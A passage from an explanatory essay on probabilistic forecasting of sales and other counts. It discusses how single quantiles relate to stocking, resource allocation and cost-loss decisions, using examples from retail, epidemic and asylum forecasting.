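With TiDE, replacing the negative binomial with the Tweedie lowered the 0.99 score on all five collections, by 0.13 to 0.97. A third option, the hurdle-shifted negative binomial, models the probability of zero separately from the size of any sale. It had lower scores than the Tweedie on Auto at every level, but not on RAF at 0.99. The negative binomial seems good enough for levels up to 0.95, and its quantiles need no rounding, but the Tweedie is the better first choice at 0.99.

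A Tweedie model needs the full Tweedie distribution to forecast quantiles well. The "Tweedie loss" in software such as LightGBM drops part of the formula and fixes the dispersion parameter at 1. This is useful for forecasting a mean, but it shortens the tail. When Damato and colleagues trained their model with this loss, its score at the 0.99 quantile on M5 rose from 1.16 to 1.37, worse than the score of in-sample quantiles.

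### From scores to stock

Quantile loss equals the cost of a decision only in the simple case where a shop chooses how much to stock each day and throws away whatever doesn't sell. Most products in these collections can be kept and sold later, and few of the studies simulate how a retailer would use the forecasts.

Spiliotis, Makridakis and colleagues (2021) tested inventory performance on the M5 data in *Product sales probabilistic forecasting*. They found that the best method depended on the quantile level and the series, and that relatively simple estimates based on past data led to better inventory performance than more sophisticated methods. Some of the simple methods were new ones they had developed, so the finding supports simple methods in general more than it supports the plain in-sample quantile.

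Kolassa doubts that Walmart is typical, because it keeps prices steady and runs few promotions. A promotion can multiply sales, and this increase can't be predicted from sales on ordinary days, so a model that uses prices should have a larger advantage at most other retailers. Theodorou, Wang and colleagues, in *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data*, found only small differences between the M5 data and those of two other grocery retailers, which weakens this objection but doesn't rule it out for shops that depend on promotions.

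Kolassa also objects that better forecasts may not change the quantity ordered. Only 18% of 929 products at a European retailer could be ordered singly, and the most common pack held 12 units. On the M5 data, 73% to 90% of the 0.975 quantile forecasts, depending on the method, were 6 units or fewer.

A pack of 12 of the shop item would last about 16 days. If the shelf is empty, the shop orders one pack whether the forecast quantile is 2 or 3. A forecast of 3 instead of 2 would only make the shop reorder with two units left instead of one, which brings the next delivery forward by a day or two.

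## When does a decision need more than one quantile?

One quantile is enough for a shop that prepares stock every morning, throws away the leftovers and knows what a missed sale and an unsold unit cost. Many decisions need more. For example, a shop that orders the item in packs of 12 has to plan for about two weeks at a time, and daily quantiles do not add up to a two-week quantile.

### Totals and peaks

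Suppose that sales on two days are independent and both follow the shop forecast.

| Level | Quantile for one day | Doubled | Quantile for the two-day total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

At level 0.95, doubling the daily quantile gives 6 units, although the two days together sell more than 4 only 4% of the time, because two busy days seldom coincide. At the median and at level 0.8, doubling gives too little, so adding quantiles is not reliably cautious. The excess at level 0.95 grows with the number of days. Seven daily 0.95 quantiles add up to 21, but the 0.95 quantile of a week's sales is 10.

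The normal distribution, whose quantile is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, shows why. Means add up, but the standard deviation of two equally uncertain, independent days is only 1.41 times that of one day. *Simultaneously Reconciled Quantile Forecasting of Hierarchically Related Time Series* (2021) uses this to prove that the quantiles of independent normal variables do not add up. (The theorem overlooks the median, which equals the mean and therefore does.)

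The answer also depends on how the days are related. If the second day always sold exactly as much as the first, the 0.95 quantile of the total would be 6, the same as the doubled figure. *Coherence is not enough* (2026) proves that, for continuous distributions, quantiles add up at every level only if the series always rise and fall together. It also notes that this is not the worst case. If every day with 4 sales were paired with a day with 3, 6% of the pairs would sell 7 units, and the 0.95 quantile would be 7.

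So even the full distribution for each day does not determine how much to order for two days, and the forecaster has to model the days jointly. Berry and West do this by simulating whole paths of sales over the next 14 days. From a large set of paths, a planner can work out the distribution of total sales, the number of days without a sale, or the chance that the total exceeds some level. Perez-Diaz and colleagues recommend the same approach for any total over a period. A planner who has only daily quantiles must assume how sales on different days are related, usually that they are independent.

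Peaks cause a similar problem. The shop item's daily 0.9 quantile is 2, but in 44% of weeks sales exceed 2 on at least one day. *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (2020) describes this problem in epidemic forecasts made by simulating many outbreaks and plotting the percentiles for each date. If an outbreak is certain to cause 4 cases in one week, equally likely to be any of the next 20, each week has a 95% chance of no cases. The 0.95 quantile is then 0 in every week, and the plot shows no outbreak. The paper reports the same underestimation of peaks in simulations for Denmark's COVID-19 forecasts.

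### Act or don't act

Some decisions have only two options. Let the shop forecast's probabilities describe a rescue service's call-outs in one night. A standby crew costs 5, and a night with 3 or more call-outs and no standby crew costs 100. In this cost-loss model, with protection cost C and loss L, protecting is cheaper on average if

P(k or more events) > C/L

Here k is 3, and the probability of 0.08 is higher than the ratio of 0.05, so the service should pay for the crew. This costs 5 a night, compared with an average of 8 without the crew.

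One quantile gives the same answer. The probability of k or more is 1 − F(k − 1), which exceeds C/L exactly when F(k − 1) < 1 − C/L. By the definition of a quantile, this holds exactly when the quantile at level 1 − C/L is k or more. The shop forecast's 0.95 quantile is 3, so the crew is worth its cost. The Poisson rival's 0.95 quantile is 2, so a service using that forecast would go without the crew.

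A quantile and a probability therefore suit different users, as *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2018) explains. The 0.95 quantile serves users whose ratio is 0.05 at any threshold, while the probability of 3 or more serves users with that threshold at any ratio. Someone whose ratio and threshold both vary needs the distribution.

They measure a forecast's value to a user as the saving over decisions that rely only on long-run frequencies, divided by the saving that perfect foresight would bring. The weekend pattern from the calibration section gives an example. If that pattern describes call-outs, 3 or more occur on 2% of weeknights, 23% of weekend nights and 8% of all nights. A forecaster who knows the pattern has this value:

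| C/L | Value of knowing the weekend pattern |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 47% |
| 0.08 | 58% |
| 0.10 | 52% |
| 0.20 | 13% |
| 0.30 | 0% |

The forecast doesn't change what users do if their ratio is below 0.02, because they pay for protection every night anyway, or above 0.23, because they never do. The forecast's value peaks where the ratio equals the long-run frequency of the event, as it does for reliable forecasts in general.

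The same calculation works with the ratio fixed and the threshold varying. For a user with a ratio of 0.1, who needs the 0.9 quantile, the forecast's value is 27% for the event "2 or more", 52% for "3 or more", and zero for "1 or more" and "4 or more". Ben Bouallègue and colleagues prove that the overall value across all thresholds equals the percentage reduction in quantile loss compared with always using the long-run quantile. Here that reduction is 25%. A single average can therefore hide that a forecast helps with only two of the four possible decisions.

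Solar radiation forecasts from the German Weather Service, tested at 32 stations, separated events from non-events well at every quantile level, scoring above 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 means no skill. In winter, they separated them better at high and low levels than in the middle, so the same system gave forecasts of different quality to users with different ratios.

### Many users

If a forecaster publishes only the shop item's 0.9 quantile, which is 2 units, the forecast suits shops for which a missed sale costs nine times as much as an unsold unit. A shop for which the two cost the same would pay 1.46 a day instead of 0.76 if it prepared 2 units. A shop for which a missed sale costs 99 times as much would pay 12.24 instead of 3.24.

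*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) proposes the Murphy diagram, a graph that shows whether one forecaster is better than the others for all users like these. The paper proves that every consistent score for a quantile, and every regular proper score for the probability of an event, is a weighted average of elementary scores. Each elementary score is the extra loss from one yes-or-no decision compared with perfect foresight. The diagram plots each forecaster's average elementary score against the ratio C/L for event probabilities, or against the threshold for a quantile at a fixed level. If one forecaster's curve never lies above another's, that forecaster is at least as good under every score in the family.

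The table shows four points of a Murphy diagram for the event "3 or more call-outs", assuming that the shop forecast is right and that the loss is 100. The event has a probability of 0.16 under the doubled-tail forecast from the section on intervals and 0.042 under the competing Poisson forecast.

| C/L | Shop forecast | Poisson rival | Doubled tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2.76 | 2.76 | 2.76 |
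| 0.06 | 5.52 | 7.52 | 5.52 |
| 0.12 | 7.04 | 7.04 | 11.04 |
| 0.20 | 6.40 | 6.40 | 6.40 |

The shop forecast is at least as good as the others at every ratio. Of the two wrong forecasts, the doubled tail is better for users with a ratio between 0.042 and 0.08, and the rival is better for those between 0.08 and 0.16. The rival has the better quadratic score, which is twice the area under the curve, so a user with a ratio of 0.06 who relied on that score would choose the worse of the two.

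With small counts, the quantile version is simple because the curve can change only at whole numbers. At level 0.95, the shop forecast is 3 and the rival forecast is 2, so their curves differ only at thresholds between 2 and 3.

Clear winners are uncommon in Ehm and colleagues' examples. In an artificial data set with ten forecasters and 21 events, one forecaster beat the other at every ratio in only three of the 45 pairs. Two surveys of expected US inflation, compared over 129 quarters, had curves that crossed, and the difference was within the margin of error throughout. For recessions, a survey of professional forecasters had a lower curve than a statistical model at every ratio, but the lead was statistically clear only at small ratios. A Murphy diagram shows which users should prefer which forecaster, but an organiser who must name one winner still has to choose a score.

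### Shared budgets

A planner who divides a fixed supply between several places needs a different quantile level for each size of supply. Suppose clinic A's need follows the shop forecast and clinic B's follows the busier weekend distribution. To leave as little need unmet as possible, the planner should send each unit to the clinic that is most likely to use it.

| Units available | To A | To B | Quantile level that gives this split |
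|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 to 0.475 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.475 to 0.55 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.55 to 0.77 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.77 to 0.80 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.80 to 0.92 |

In every row, both clinics receive their quantiles at the same level, but that level depends on the supply. If the clinics report only their 0.9 quantiles, 2 and 3, the planner can't tell how to divide 2 units. Dividing them in proportion to those quantiles would give each clinic one unit after rounding, although both units should go to B.

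The allocation score, which Gerding and colleagues devised for epidemic forecasts, rates a forecast by how well it would have guided such a split. The evaluator divides the supply to minimize the unmet need expected under the forecast, then counts the unmet need that results and subtracts what would have remained with perfect foresight. The score is proper because forecasters who report their true beliefs get the split that minimizes the unmet need they expect.

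"Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules" applies the allocation score to two-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 50 US states and Washington DC during the Omicron wave of 2021/22, with a hypothetical supply of 15,000 units. The table compares the allocation score with the weighted interval score (WIS), which averages quantile losses over many levels.

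| Forecast | Allocation score, 3 January 2022 | WIS, 3 January | Allocation score, 13 weeks | WIS, 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 133 | 502 | 81 |
| Hub ensemble | 873 | 159 | 389 | 70 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 | 1,473 | 155 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 | 643 | 112 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 1,540 | 129 | 526 | 67 |
| Split by population | 865 | – | 464 | – |

On 3 January, JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS of ten models and the third-worst allocation score. Its forecasts were closer to the actual numbers in many states, but an allocation based on them would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select forecast too few admissions almost everywhere, but its forecasts better reflected the states' relative needs. Over 13 weeks, the models' rankings on the two scores were broadly similar.

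Splitting the supply by population, which needs no forecast, beat every model except the hub's main ensemble over the 13 weeks, a result the WIS could not have shown.

A forecast can get a good allocation score even when its total is wrong. In an example with two places, Gerding and colleagues double the forecast need in both, and the split and the score stay the same. A good allocation score is therefore no evidence that a government can use the forecast to decide how many units to buy. The study also had to reconstruct full distributions from 23 submitted quantiles, and the teams did not know their forecasts would be scored this way. Gerding and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the score improper in their application, and suggest that a future hub ask teams for the allocations themselves.

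### Costs that are not proportional

The newsvendor rule also fails when there is a fixed cost. With costs of 9 and 1, preparing 2 units instead of none saves the shop 4.50 a day on average. If using the kitchen at all costs 5, the shop should prepare nothing. The Poisson rival also has a 0.9 quantile of 2, but under its probabilities the saving is 5.09, so a shop that relied on it would open the kitchen. Because the two forecasts have the same quantile but lead to opposite decisions, the shop needs the whole distribution to choose correctly.

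When goods don't spoil, a fixed charge per delivery makes it worthwhile to order for several days at once, so the decision again depends on total demand over those days. *Inventory Control Using a Lévy Process for Evaluating Total Costs* (2025) models cumulative demand as a steady trend plus a Poisson process and calculates ordering, holding and shortage costs together.

The other common case is a large extra cost once a shortage passes some limit. Suppose a hospital ward has the same costs of 9 and 1 for a piece of equipment, plus a penalty of 50 whenever two or more patients go without. Under the shop forecast, the penalty raises the best stock from 2 to 3, with an average cost of 2.54. The Poisson rival gives 4 or more patients a probability of 0.008 instead of 0.03, so its best stock stays at 2. If the shop forecast is right, stocking 2 has an average cost of 3.84.

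The expected shortfall summarizes the tail by averaging the outcomes in the worst cases. In the worst 5% of cases, the shop forecast averages 3.6 events. If its 3% chance of 4 events were a 3% chance of 100, the 0.95 quantile would still be 3, but the expected shortfall would be 61.2. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) extends the graphs of Ehm and colleagues to forecasts that pair a quantile with its expected shortfall.

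### Asylum applications

Governments planning reception places for asylum seekers worry most about the upper tail. *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (Zens and Bijak, 2026) argues that a forecast that is too low can cause a humanitarian bottleneck, while one that is too high usually leaves beds empty for a while. Zens and Bijak forecast monthly applications in the 27 EU countries with 57 versions of a model and scored 100 forecasts per country at each horizon. Besides the log score and the ranked probability score (RPS), they used quantile loss at level 0.95 and an upper-tail score, which adds up quantile loss over the levels from 0.90 to 0.999.

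The best version for each country beat a simple benchmark by about 10% on the RPS, 25% on the 0.95 quantile and 23% on the upper-tail score. These gains are somewhat overstated, because Zens and Bijak picked the best of 57 versions on the same months they used for scoring. Most of the counts are large, and the gain on the upper-tail score was only 4% to 5% in Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia, where the median is 20 to 35 applications a month.

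The best model often depended on the score used. The same version scored best on the RPS and the upper-tail score in only 9 of the 27 countries. The same version scored best on the 0.95 quantile and the upper-tail score in 16, and in some of the other 11 the two best versions were nearly identical. For picking a model, one well-chosen quantile was therefore a fair substitute for the whole upper tail, and a better one than the RPS.

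Some governments already plan with more than one quantile. Zens and Bijak mention that the Dutch budget for asylum reception has to lie between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the forecast distribution.

### The case for one number

A single quantile is easy to act on, because anyone can follow the instruction "Prepare 2 units." For a single place, a single day and proportional costs, no other information from the same forecast would lower the shop's average cost.

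A single quantile can also be quick to check. At level 0.9, the shop needs about 64 days of sales before the advantage of 2 units over 1 reaches two standard errors. Showing that 2 is better than 3 takes about 740 days, but choosing 3 by mistake costs much less than choosing 1. Coverage is harder to interpret. Zens and Bijak count an outcome equal to the quantile as half covered. This works well for their large counts, but it would make a perfect 0.9 quantile for the shop item appear to cover only 86% of days.

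The usual objection to publishing a full distribution, that it is too much for people to take in, is stronger for hospital admissions in a large state than for a slow-selling item, where the full distribution is five numbers. A forecaster can print all five under the recommended quantile so that a shop with different costs can find its own. Weekly totals can't be worked out from those five numbers, so anyone who orders by the week should also ask for simulated paths.
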